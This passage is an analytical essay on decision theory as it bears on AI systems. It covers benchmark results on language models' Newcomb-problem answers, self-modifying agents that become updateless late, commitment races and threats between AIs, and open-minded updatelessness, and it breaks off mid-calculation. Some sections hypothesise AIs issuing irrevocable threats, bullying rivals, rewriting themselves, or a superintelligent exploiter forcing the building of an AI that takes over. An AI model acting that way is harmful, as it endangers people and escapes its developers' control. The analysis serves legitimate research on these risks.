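Language models agree with each other much more than philosophers do. The main test is DTBench, which the researchers who trained Kimi K2.6 also used. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents will do. Of the questions, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case, and the other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the objective questions right.

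In 2024, Oesterheld and his colleagues found that models that were more capable in general, and better at the questions with correct answers, were more likely to favour one-boxing. Current models get nearly all of those questions right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The connection with attitudes has persisted. In 2026, the benchmark's makers found a correlation of 0.97 between Anthropic models' scores on these questions and their preference for EDT's answers over CDT's. The correlation was 0.55 for OpenAI's models and about 0.8 for all the models together.

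Other tests had similar results. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, gave 64 Newcomb-like problems to 15 leading models and collected 5,760 responses. Average support for evidential decision theory was 84%. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

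One could read this as early evidence of convergence. Models move away from CDT as they understand decision theory better, which is what one would expect if the arguments against CDT were good. The benchmark's makers also found that general capability predicted a model's attitude to a scenario even after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario. But DTBench provides little evidence about which theory the models are moving toward. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the benchmark can't detect functional decision theory. One of the benchmark's makers replied that EDT and functional decision theory almost always agree on its questions, so the trend fits either theory equally well, and two models with the same score could belong to different classes.

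The models' answers also depend on how people ask. One researcher reported that Claude Fable 5 takes both boxes under his standard wording, but takes one when he tells it to ignore what philosophers think. Every model tested in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) took one box, but pilot results suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, which has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

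*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* helps check whether models follow a theory or remember an answer. All seven models it tested took one box in the standard problem. The author then reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential reasoner now expects $990.99 from taking one box and $1,010.01 from taking both, so EDT, LDT and CDT all recommend taking both. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models switched to taking both. Grok calculated about the same two values but still took one box, which would be justified only if the predictor were right more than 99.95% of the time. It seems to have repeated the familiar answer even though the reasons for it no longer applied.

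### Seven readers of the same books

Developers train their models on much of the same text, including the forums where people argue about Newcomb's problem, so agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a judge picks the right answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. If seven such judges reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right, starting from even odds, are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1. If six of them copied the seventh, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Models from different companies are somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows how close they are to either.

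The Kimi experiment gives some idea of how much such text can matter. After training in dilemmas against its twin, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. Yet the old answer returned when the question named *LessWrong*. Asked whether the forum recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the model said no all 20 times, and in its written reasoning it tended to persuade itself that the forum was right to call cooperation rational.

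The models may agree because they were trained on much of the same text, because human raters prefer answers that sound cooperative, because companies train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, or because one-boxing is right. The correlation with capability doesn't show which explanation is right, because a more capable model is better at weighing arguments and also better at recalling what it has read or guessing what its developers want. Among Anthropic's flagship models, the preference for EDT's answers tracks release date as closely as it tracks capability, so any gradual change in how the company trains its models could have produced the same trend.

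A better test would start with models that favor different theories. Researchers could remove discussions of decision theory from the training data, train some models towards CDT and others towards EDT, and then let each group work through new problems and revise its views. If both groups came to favor the same theory, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than seven models giving an answer they had all read.

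## What an agent loses by becoming updateless late

Even if the models trained towards CDT and EDT in that experiment all came to favour updateless reasoning, they could still behave differently from each other and from an agent that had always been updateless. This is because an agent that rewrites itself uses its old standard to choose its new procedure. If the agent sees nothing to gain, by that standard, from taking certain predictions, coins or distant agents into account, its new procedure will ignore them too.

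### Scanned at six, rewritten at seven

Suppose a CDT agent will play two Newcomb games later this morning, each against a different perfect predictor. The first predictor scanned the agent at 6:00 and has already filled the boxes for its game. The second will scan the agent at 8:00. If the agent can rewrite itself at 7:00, it will build a successor that takes both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second.

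Let *p* be the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the 6:00 predictor put the million in. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can change *p*, so it uses the same *p* for every design it could build:

| Design | Value by the agent's reckoning at 7:00 | What the design actually earns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using CDT | $1,000,000 × *p* + $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Take one box only if the scan comes after 7:00 | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
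| Always take one box | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The agent builds the design in the middle row because, whatever *p* is, it looks $1,000 better than always taking one box. But the 6:00 predictor had already predicted both the rewrite and the successor's choice, so it left the opaque box empty. The successor gets $1,000 from that game and $1,000,000 from the other. If the agent had been the kind to choose the bottom row, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and the agent would have earned $2,000,000.

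According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment of rewriting has "magical significance" for the successor. A UDT agent chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice. Son of CDT does this only for things its creation could influence. Any agents it builds, even years later, will keep the same cut-off. At noon, a replacement that took one box against the 6:00 predictor would still look $1,000 worse to Son of CDT.

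The cut-off depends on whether the rewrite affects the prediction, not on when the prediction is made. Suppose a rival company copied the agent's code at 6:00, and at 8:00 it uses the copy to predict what the rewritten agent will do. Although this prediction comes after the rewrite, the rewrite doesn't affect it, so the successor takes both boxes. If a developer publishes a system's code before the system rewrites itself, many others might be able to make such predictions.

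### Ten coins, four of them seen

An EDT agent would take one box against both predictors without rewriting itself. But in the counterfactual mugging, it would refuse to pay once it knew the coin had landed tails.

Suppose an EDT agent is involved in ten of these muggings, each with its own fair coin and accurate predictor. All ten coins have landed, but nobody has asked the agent for money yet. When it first considers rewriting itself, it has looked at four of the coins and seen that all four landed tails. Paying for those four would cost $400 and give the agent no evidence of a reward, because it already knows how they landed. For each of the other six, a successor that pays on tails is worth $4,950 on average. The agent therefore builds a successor that will pay for the six coins the agent hasn't seen and refuse to pay for the four it has.

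From the standpoint before the agent had seen any of the coins, the values are:

Updateless from the start: 10 × $4,950 = $49,500

Updateless after four coins: 6 × $4,950 = $29,700

Forfeited: 4 × $4,950 = $19,800

An EDT agent's cut-off depends on what it has learned. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that such an agent can gain from a commitment made long after the coin has landed, as long as it doesn't know the result. A CDT agent would make the commitment only if the predictor were going to base its forecast on a later version of the agent. If all ten predictors had already made their forecasts, a CDT agent that hadn't seen any of the coins would build a successor that never paid, and would forfeit the whole $49,500.

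### Choosing a policy and building a successor

Garrabrant, whose complaints about "Son of X" prompted Christiano's defence of delegation, thinks becoming updateless and building a successor are the same thing. His argument starts from a problem with mathematical facts.

An updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy without using what it has observed. This is easy enough when the predictor flips a coin. But suppose the predictor instead uses the millionth digit of π, counting even as heads and odd as tails. Even if nobody tells the agent the digit, it might calculate it while working out the best policy. Garrabrant proposes limiting how much the agent can compute before it chooses. The agent treats anything it can't work out within that limit as unknown, and its policy specifies what to do for each possible result of the harder calculations.

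One could write such a policy as a list that gives one action if the digit is even and another if it is odd, or as a single program that calculates the digit and then takes the listed action. So when an agent with little computing power chooses a policy, it is choosing a program to run once it has more, which is also what an agent does when it builds a successor. Garrabrant concludes that if an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, the updateless version of its decision theory and the "Son" of that theory are the same. The limited agent still needs some way of choosing the program, and if it uses CDT, the result is Son of CDT.

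If Garrabrant is right, every real updateless agent is updateless only from some point onwards, and an agent can get further from the ideal just by thinking. For example, two copies of an EDT agent might start with the same memories, but one spends the night calculating digits of π while the other does nothing. By morning, the first copy has forfeited value on every bet that depends on those digits.

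Choosing a policy earlier also has a drawback, because the agent knows less when it chooses. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a reader imagines a predictor who would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that would hand over $1 if it weren't. The second prime is 3. An agent that knew so little arithmetic that it gave 4 an even chance would value a policy of paying at $49.50, but it would also know too little to choose a policy for anything else. The difficulty is less obvious if the bet is about whether some enormous number is prime. The agent could look at the last digit, run a quick test that catches most numbers that aren't prime, or keep going until it is sure. There is no clear point at which it knows enough to choose well but doesn't yet know the outcome of the bet. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) raises the question of whether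 full updatelessness is achievable at all for bets on mathematical facts.

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant treats the problem as one of delegation. With an ordinary coin, the early agent can write down a simple policy that it understands, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. With mathematics, the later selves know more than the early agent did, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand and ensure that the program still does what it wants. Garrabrant groups this with the problem of getting a powerful AI to do what a person wants. An AI that commits itself early therefore has much the same difficulty with its later self as its developers have with the AI. It also has to decide how long to think before committing, which is a problem because other agents may be watching.

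### Who would have received the money

The CDT agent's $999,000 loss and the EDT agent's $19,800 loss are of different kinds. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which updateless reasoning benefits the agent in the situation it is in, from "mixed-upside" cases, in which it benefits only other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in.

Its example of an all-upside case is a version of Newcomb's problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The player has far more computing power than the predictor and knows the predictor's code. It could run the code, find out what the prediction was, and take both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the player, but it can work out that the player would do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the player gets $1,000. If the player had settled on taking only the opaque box without running the code, the predictor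 could have worked that out too, and the player itself would have received $1,000,000.

The 6:00 predictor is similar, because an agent that reliably took one box would itself receive the million. A causal theorist will answer that the box was already empty at 7:00, so the agent did as well as it could. Still, two agents could go through the same morning and finish with measurably different amounts, $2,000,000 and $1,001,000.

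Nobody can count the EDT agent's $19,800 in this way. The agent has seen four tails, so paying would leave it $400 poorer. The $10,000 prizes would go only to versions of the agent that saw heads. The amount also depends on the agent's prior. If it had originally given heads a 0.5% chance, a policy of paying for one coin would have had an expected value of −$49.50. The agent can check whether the coin is fair, but it may have no similar way to check what probability it should originally have given to a mathematical statement.

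The $19,800 is a loss by the standard of the agent before it saw the coins, but by the standard of the agent that has seen them, refusing saves $400. One reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought that the earlier standard must take precedence, because an agent offered a rewrite today, ahead of tomorrow's mugging, should accept it on ordinary grounds. The reader concluded that no AI would keep a less than fully updateless theory for long. The argument seems right about tomorrow's coin, but it gives the agent no reason to pay on a coin toss it saw yesterday.

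A principle about sequences of choices doesn't settle the matter either. Schwarz discusses it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on the philosopher Arif Ahmed's work. The principle forbids making a series of choices that one knows in advance will leave one worse off than some identifiable alternative. An agent that refuses in all ten muggings will very probably be worse off than one that pays. But the chance that all ten coins land tails is 1 in 1,024, and in that case refusing saves $1,000. The agent therefore doesn't *know* in advance that it will be worse off, so refusing doesn't violate the principle.

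A developer might have a practical reason to prefer the earlier standard. Suppose she runs a thousand copies of the agent, each with its own ten coins. About half of the coins the copies see will land heads, so copies that were updateless from the start would earn her about $19.8 million more than copies that became updateless after seeing four coins. With that many separate gambles, her actual earnings would be close to the ex ante value. If the only gamble were on a single mathematical fact or on whether some distant civilization exists, the results wouldn't average out this way, and she would take a definite loss because of the odds somebody once assigned.

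There are also reasons to doubt the earlier agent's judgement. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, shares the intuition that one should do what looked best beforehand, and grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to do well by its prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get trapped by their priors and would coordinate less well. An agent that waited to become updateless would lose some value as judged by its earlier beliefs, but might be better off.

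### Agents who are always out of reach

The losses could be much larger if there are agents elsewhere who reason as the AI does. Oesterheld introduces this possibility with a game similar to the token game, but with twenty players who think alike. Each must choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for herself. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. He thinks a player should give, for the same reason that an EDT agent gives its token to its copy.

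In another version, the amounts are a thousand times higher and the other nineteen players are copies of the first. If the copying will happen tonight, a CDT agent will rewrite itself today to give, and each player will get $38,000. If the copying happened last night, rewriting itself today would be too late to influence the copies, so the agent takes the money, as they do, and each gets $5,000.

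For a CDT agent, similar agents in distant parts of the universe are like the copies made last night. Oesterheld thinks the universe, or a multiverse, probably contains a vast number of agents, some of whom think about these problems as people on Earth do. They would have different goals, and each could sometimes do a lot for the others' goals while giving up little of its own. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little suffering is left. It can reduce the suffering slightly further, which is worth 1 unit by its own standard, or do something worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value art and science. Helping them is evidence that similar agents will also help agents with other goals, and some of those similar agents could easily relieve a great deal of suffering where they live.

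The agents don't have to be very similar for this to matter. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

Even a CDT agent that rewrote itself in its first second would be too late to influence these agents, so its successors would never cooperate with them. Oesterheld allows one partial exception. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits into branches, so near-copies of the agent keep coming into existence after it rewrites itself. The agent would have a causal reason to make itself cooperate with those copies.

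An EDT agent keeps more when it rewrites itself. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that the agent's successor would keep trying to benefit the agents that the original agent was correlated with at the time of the rewrite. The successor would look for more evidence about who those agents were and change whom it helped accordingly. But if it later became correlated with other agents, the new correlation would give it no reason to help them.

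An EDT agent risks learning too much before it commits itself. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells each player in the game that nearly all the others will take the money. A player who believes this can no longer treat her own choice as evidence about theirs, so she takes the money too. Since everyone has heard the same thing, almost everyone does. An AI might put itself in this position by modelling distant civilizations in enough detail to work out what they would do. Oesterheld warns that finding out whether others cooperate could harm an agent that has not properly committed itself first.

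The distinction between the two types of updatelessness applies here too. An agent that cooperates while it doesn't know the others' choices expects this to benefit its goals in places that it believes exist but will never see. Once it knows that the others won't cooperate, its cooperation could benefit its goals only in a world that it has already ruled out. The CDT agent misses even the benefits in places it believes exist, so if EDT or LDT is right, its makers' goals really do fare worse.

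Oesterheld would like AI systems to discover this kind of cooperation for themselves, partly because they might correct mistakes in his reasoning and could drop the idea if they found that no such agents existed. But he thinks the main way to achieve this is to ensure that an AI uses the right decision theory. A CDT agent that improved itself only by its own standard would not arrive at this kind of cooperation.

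### Whether the cut-off is permanent

By its own calculation, a CDT agent gains $1,000 by writing its successor an exception for predictors who scanned it earlier. This answers the objection that the agent has no motive to write the exception and so would not build a successor with a cut-off. However, the agent must also be able to write the exception. Suppose it can only keep CDT or always take one box. At 7:00, always taking one box looks $998,000 better, so the agent chooses that. The 6:00 predictor foresaw this and put the million in. The agent with fewer options therefore earns $2,000,000, compared with $1,001,000 for the agent that could write the exception.

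An AI system that could change itself only by further training might have trouble learning to take one box against later predictors without also learning to take one box against earlier ones. Training Kimi K2.6 on one kind of dilemma, for example, also changed its answers to other questions about decision theory. A system that could edit its own code precisely would be able to separate the two cases more easily.

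An argument might also persuade an agent to adopt the earlier standpoint. Oesterheld says that someone who had reasoned correctly about self-modification all along would pay in the counterfactual mugging without having committed to it. An agent that accepted this could ask what it *would* have committed to before it saw the coins, and do that. It would then pay the $400 for the four tails. If the predictors had foreseen its change of mind, they would also have paid it for any coins that landed heads, and becoming updateless late would have cost it nothing, even by the standard of its earliest self. People who take up a new decision theory as adults don't usually make an exception for everything that happened before they heard of it, and an AI might not either.

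This would take the kind of philosophical reasoning that Dai wants from AI. By EDT's standard, paying the $400 gains the agent nothing, so an agent that repaired itself only by that standard would keep the money. The agent would probably also have to encounter the argument before it rewrote itself, because a successor designed to refuse to pay on those four coins would have no reason to revise the design. Oesterheld bases his case for updatelessness on the value of committing in advance. He mentions other justifications that don't depend on this, but calls them more complicated and not well established.

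An agent that returned to an earlier standpoint would also have to decide how far back to go. It could use what it knew that morning, what it knew when its developers first switched it on, or what it could have worked out from the initial conditions of the universe. Each choice could commit it to different payments.

None of these writers measures how much value is at stake. Oesterheld gives an example calculation of the gains from cooperating with distant agents, but says some of its assumptions are unrealistic. He also thinks this kind of cooperation rarely matters between people on Earth, who are far fewer and have other ways to cooperate. It may matter more for software, but the largest potential losses still involve distant agents, and nobody can observe how many of them there are or how closely they resemble an AI built here. A developer who cares only about Earth could reasonably decide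 the risk is small, but one who also cares about places she can never affect has a reason not to start her system on CDT, and she has to act on it before the system rewrites itself.

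## How early commitments can fix bad outcomes

An early commitment that an agent can't take back can lock in a bad outcome, because the agent knows least at the beginning and will be stuck with any mistakes it was making at the time. Agents still seem to have a good reason to commit early, since one that becomes updateless late gives up value on whatever it has already learned. Other agents have the same reason to hurry, and two hasty commitments can be incompatible.

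In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a contest in which each agent tries to commit before the others do. He worries that developers could accidentally start such a contest by building a very capable AI and letting it modify itself.

### Committing blind

The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash.

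Suppose two AI systems want the same site for a data centre, and each can insist on it or yield. If both yield, they share the site and get 3 each. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither yields, they wreck the site and get nothing.

Before they meet, one system can commit itself to insisting without finding out what the other has done. If the other has already committed, the system gets 0. Otherwise the other learns of the commitment and yields, and the system gets 4. Alternatively, the system can wait and find out. It then yields and gets 2 if the other has committed, and shares the site and gets 3 if not. Let *p* be the probability that the other has already committed:

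Commit blind: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 4*p*

Wait: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 3 = 3 − *p*

Committing blind is better than waiting only if *p* is below 1/3. At *p* = 0.2, for example, committing blind is worth 3.2 and waiting is worth 2.8.

But the other system can make the same calculation. If each starts by estimating a 0.2 chance that the other will commit, both commit and get nothing, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. If each starts with an estimate of 0.5, both wait to guard against a commitment that the other doesn't make. The estimate is correct only if each system commits exactly a third of the time. Each then gets about 2.67 on average, and one meeting in nine ends with a wrecked site. Systems might learn to behave this way if they met often, but a single meeting gives them no record to learn from.

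Committing blind is less attractive when the loss from neither system yielding is larger. If each would lose 100, committing is better only if *p*, the chance that the rival also commits, is below about 1%. But a system that expects its rival to be this cautious can be more confident that the rival is waiting, which makes committing more attractive again.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo attributes these races to *consequentialists*, by which he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully because it will threaten anyone it expects to give in and not retaliate. It is also a coward because it gives in to a credible threat even when the other side deliberately created the danger.

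Reputation usually limits how well threats work between people. A child who hands over his lunch money today can expect the bully back tomorrow, so even a consequentialist child might refuse. Kokotajlo thinks this limit could be weaker for AI, because one threat could be so large that later encounters hardly matter, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. A system that can edit its own code can also commit itself far more easily than a person can. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been much more serious if she could have made herself carry it out.

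An agent commits "first" if the other agent learns of its commitment while still free to adapt, even if the commitment comes later in time. For example, an AI built in 2030 could predict what an AI built in 2040 will insist on and give way to it. Agents that can predict each other can therefore race to commit first even if they can't communicate. Bluffing doesn't help an agent whose rivals can follow its reasoning.

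Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might make a dangerous commitment, because the incentive to hurry pushes agents to commit before they have had time to learn which commitments are wise. He imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

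Suppose the two AIs meet years later and have to divide 100 processors. The first can use at most 50, while the second can use all of them. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 for the first and 67 for the second. The first AI insists on the Nash solution and the second on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so together they demand 117 processors. Each judges the other's demand unfair and fights, even though both had committed only to resisting unfairness.

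Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, though he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than giving AI the right values. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 out of $10, he would use the policy from the ultimatum game and refuse slightly more than one time in six. The other side would then get less on average than the $5 from an even split, however early they committed.

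Critics pointed out that this policy deters only opponents who adjust to it. An opponent who had sincerely concluded that $6 was fair might have adopted a similar policy of punishing lower offers. With both policies in force, the two sides would lose the whole $10 about one time in six. That is much better than certain war, but two reasonable attempts to be fair would still lead to a loss. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing what a solution should look like and doesn't know how to derive one from first principles.

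### How long to think before choosing a policy

This problem is particularly hard for updateless agents, because choosing a policy amounts to making many commitments at once. The agent must decide how much to compute before choosing a policy. Dai thinks that an agent that computes too little will have poor probabilities for mathematical and logical facts and could choose a terrible policy, while one that computes too much will work out what other agents have committed to and adapt to them, which weakens its bargaining position.

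An agent that calculates too many digits of π loses some bets but need not affect anyone else's choice, whereas rival AI builders affect each other. Suppose each of two builders would get the best policy by letting its AI think for 1,000 hours. If the first builder stops its AI at 900 hours, its policy will be slightly worse, but its AI is less likely to have discovered the second AI's commitments, and the second AI may discover the first's commitments and adapt to them. The second builder now has a reason to stop its AI at 800 hours. Each reduction makes the policies worse, but neither builder wants its AI to be the one that thinks longer. Dai called this an arms race and said he didn't know how to avoid it.

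His example of an AI that simulates another agent for too long works in the same way. Suppose the AI in the data centre dispute simulates its rival in enough detail to learn whether the rival will insist. If the rival expects this, it knows that the AI will adapt, so it will get 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. The rival therefore commits to insisting, and the AI discovers this, yields and gets 2.

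If the rival had expected the AI to choose without looking, insisting would have been a gamble. The rival would have gained 1 if the AI yielded and lost 2 if the AI insisted, so insisting would have been worthwhile only if the AI was more than two-thirds likely to yield. By looking, the AI removes that risk. The rival only needs to know how the AI reasons, without receiving any message or observing the simulation.

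Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and isn't sure it has a good solution, even in theory. He thinks the outcome may be a messy mixture of racing and trading, with each agent trying to commit as cleverly as it can. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare where governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to be at least as good at creating such order.

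Dai replied that AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better than people at resisting threats. They could also lose more than people lose to human exploiters. A human exploiter who wants its victims' labour has to keep them alive and reasonably content, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let that AI take over. Deferring to human judgement would therefore help with commitment races only if people judge such races well.

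### Commitments an agent can revise

An agent might get some of the benefit of committing early without locking in its early ignorance. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that may have failed to think of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. When a *closed-minded* agent discovers such a possibility, it keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what probability it should have assigned to the possibility at the outset, then switches to whichever policy still available would have looked best at that point.

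One example is another game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who perfectly predicts her response and then moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice will never swerve, so she adopts that policy and expects to get 0. She hasn't considered that he might be "crazy" and refuse to swerve whatever she does.

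The predictor then refuses to swerve, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, and if he is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability *c* she should originally have given to his being crazy, and compares two policies:

Never swerve: −10 × *c*

Swerve if he doesn't: −1

She swerves if *c* is above 10%. If she decides that *c* should have been 50%, never swerving was worth −5, so she changes her plan. If she decides on 5%, never swerving was worth −0.5, so she drives on and risks the crash. She is still updateless, because she doesn't count his refusal to swerve as evidence that he is crazy. An agent that just chose the best response to his refusal would always swerve.

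Open-mindedness can be exploited. If *c* is above 10%, a normal predictor can foresee that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors. He therefore refuses to swerve, which makes her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by being open-minded only when nobody could exploit it, but then she would never swerve in this game and would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best with its improved prior and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they would accept some exploitation.

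In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski defends open-mindedness with a longer version of the counterfactual mugging. The predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. By the agent's original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent that can afford it pays forever. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would eventually feel foolish for giving so much money to benefit a world that never existed.

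He also argues that fixed priors are hard to combine with learning. To learn what kind of world it is in, an agent has to start with a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds. But an updateless agent keeps giving weight to outcomes in those worlds after it has found out that it isn't in them, just as it must still allow for a rival predictor who pays agents for refusing.

Demski's most useful example for AI concerns whose prior to use. Suppose people want an AI to be updateless with respect to their own prior, but they have only narrowed it down to two candidates. The AI will be able to work out which is right. If it commits now to an even mixture of the two, it will keep giving half the weight to the wrong one, which could be catastrophic by the standard of the right one. The people would clearly want it to find out which is right before committing. Demski thinks that even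 an agent reasoning about its own prior is in a similar position, since it is still learning which prior it ought to use. He concludes that agents should be updateless about some things and not others, but he has no general rule for telling which is which.

One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, said that the original idea let an agent revise its prior after becoming aware of new possibilities or reflecting on the principles for setting priors. DiGiovanni goes further with what he calls *really open-minded updatelessness*, which lets an agent adopt any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, including a better understanding of what makes a plan good.

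He gives an example of how a closed mind can lose in bargaining. Alice fears too much conflict with Bob, so she irrevocably commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She hasn't thought of Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers. If they are dividing $10, Bob can offer her $2.01 and keep $7.99. If she had accepted that offer only 62% of the time, he would have expected about $4.95 from making it, and would have done better to offer her $5. Her commitment costs her almost $3, and discovering the better policy afterwards doesn't help her.

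DiGiovanni's version would let Alice switch, but somebody must first specify what "maximally wise" means. A careless specification could bind an AI to a theory of belief that it later rejects. The commitment also has to be firm enough to influence others. If Bob thinks Alice will judge whatever avoids a fight to be wise, her open-minded commitment to refuse low offers won't deter him from making them.

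### Learning gives others influence

Soto doubts that updateless agents would do better on average in complex environments, and argues that the tension between learning and committing doesn't go away. Information helps an agent choose well, but an agent that responds to what others do gives them some control over its choices. In Chicken, a player who swerves whenever the other doesn't will never crash, but anyone who knows this can make her swerve by going straight.

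Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises when it decides. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still influence it through that information. If it doesn't, the agent has in effect chosen its policy without the information. Refusing to look at the other player's move isn't enough either, because thinking about the other player's incentives can reveal their likely move.

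Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that a rational agent should never need to fear information, because an updateless agent responds to it as its earlier self would have wanted. That's right if the earlier self had a good idea of how to respond to everything the agent might learn. Soto worries that the earlier self may have thought for three seconds, become alarmed about commitment races, and decided to be aggressive.

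Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, since the agents a superintelligence has to predict may be equally advanced. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, but he allows that they might notice that some kinds of learning are usually safe. Kokotajlo has similarly suggested that an AI could study bargaining in general but avoid thinking about what particular adversaries would do until it has found strategies with good properties.

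Agents could also try to make collisions less harmful. Suppose the two systems arrange to get 1 each, instead of 0, if both insist on the data centre site. That helps if they collide, but it also raises the value of committing blind to 4 − 3*p*, which is better than waiting whenever *p* is below 1/2, rather than only when it is below 1/3. More systems might then commit. A *safe Pareto improvement* is meant to avoid this. Roughly, each side bargains as it would have without the arrangement, and they replace only the destructive outcome. DiGiovanni notes that it's unclear how to specify what a side "would have" done, and two AIs could interpret this differently.

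### Reflecting while others commit

An AI told to reflect before acting on any decision theory could still design chips or run a laboratory. But it would have to postpone rewriting its decision procedure, since the rewrite would fix many policies at once. It would also have to postpone making irrevocable threats, refusals and promises to accept, including modest ones like Alice's, and running detailed simulations of agents it might later bargain with.

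Waiting is a policy that rivals can predict. If a rival is sure that the AI will wait, it gets 4 by committing and 3 by sharing, so it commits and leaves the AI with 2. To avoid a hasty commitment, it might be acceptable to lose part of a data centre site, but not to lose control of every system the developer will ever build.

The AI could try to discourage opponents from making themselves stubborn by treating them differently from opponents who have always been stubborn. One participant in the discussion of commitment races suggested, for a game of chicken, swerving for a driver who has always been mad but crashing into one who made himself mad to win. If the second driver foresees the crash, he has no reason to go mad. For this to work, the AI would have to tell the two apart, and others would have to believe that it would accept the crash. It would therefore need to make at least this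 commitment before it finished reflecting, though it could leave the details open to revision.

Rivals on Earth might also agree to postpone binding commitments if each could verify that the others were waiting. Nobody can make such an agreement with distant civilizations, but an AI that hadn't tried to predict them could spend a decade on philosophy without losing anything to them just because of the delay. It would lose if it discovered their commitments during that time and gave in to them, or if they could foresee that it would eventually give in.

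## Parts of an agent's reasoning that its own reflection cannot repair

Even with no rivals and unlimited time, an AI might never find some of its own mistakes. It could be like a shopkeeper whose only scale reads 5% heavy. Weighing the same flour again won't reveal the fault, and neither will checking the scale against weights he made with it. He would need a neighbour with another scale, or a customer who weighed her flour at home.

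Whether an AI can repair a faulty part of its reasoning depends partly on whether it uses that part to judge possible replacements, and on whether the fault would make its observations differ from what it expected. Yudkowsky expects an AI with a mistaken belief about gravity to correct it as its general knowledge grows. Objects would keep falling at speeds the AI hadn't predicted, and it could use the rest of its physics to work out why. Repair is least likely when the AI must rely on the faulty part to judge the repair and nothing it sees would surprise it. A CDT agent, for example, judges other decision theories by their causal effects, and in Newcomb's problem it isn't surprised to find the opaque box empty.

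### Odds that evidence can't change

An agent that reasons by probability revises its odds on a hypothesis with a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false

Suppose a factory's AI starts with odds of 1 to 10¹² that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. On each cold morning, it sees something ten times more likely if the valve sticks. After twelve such mornings, the odds are even:

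10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1

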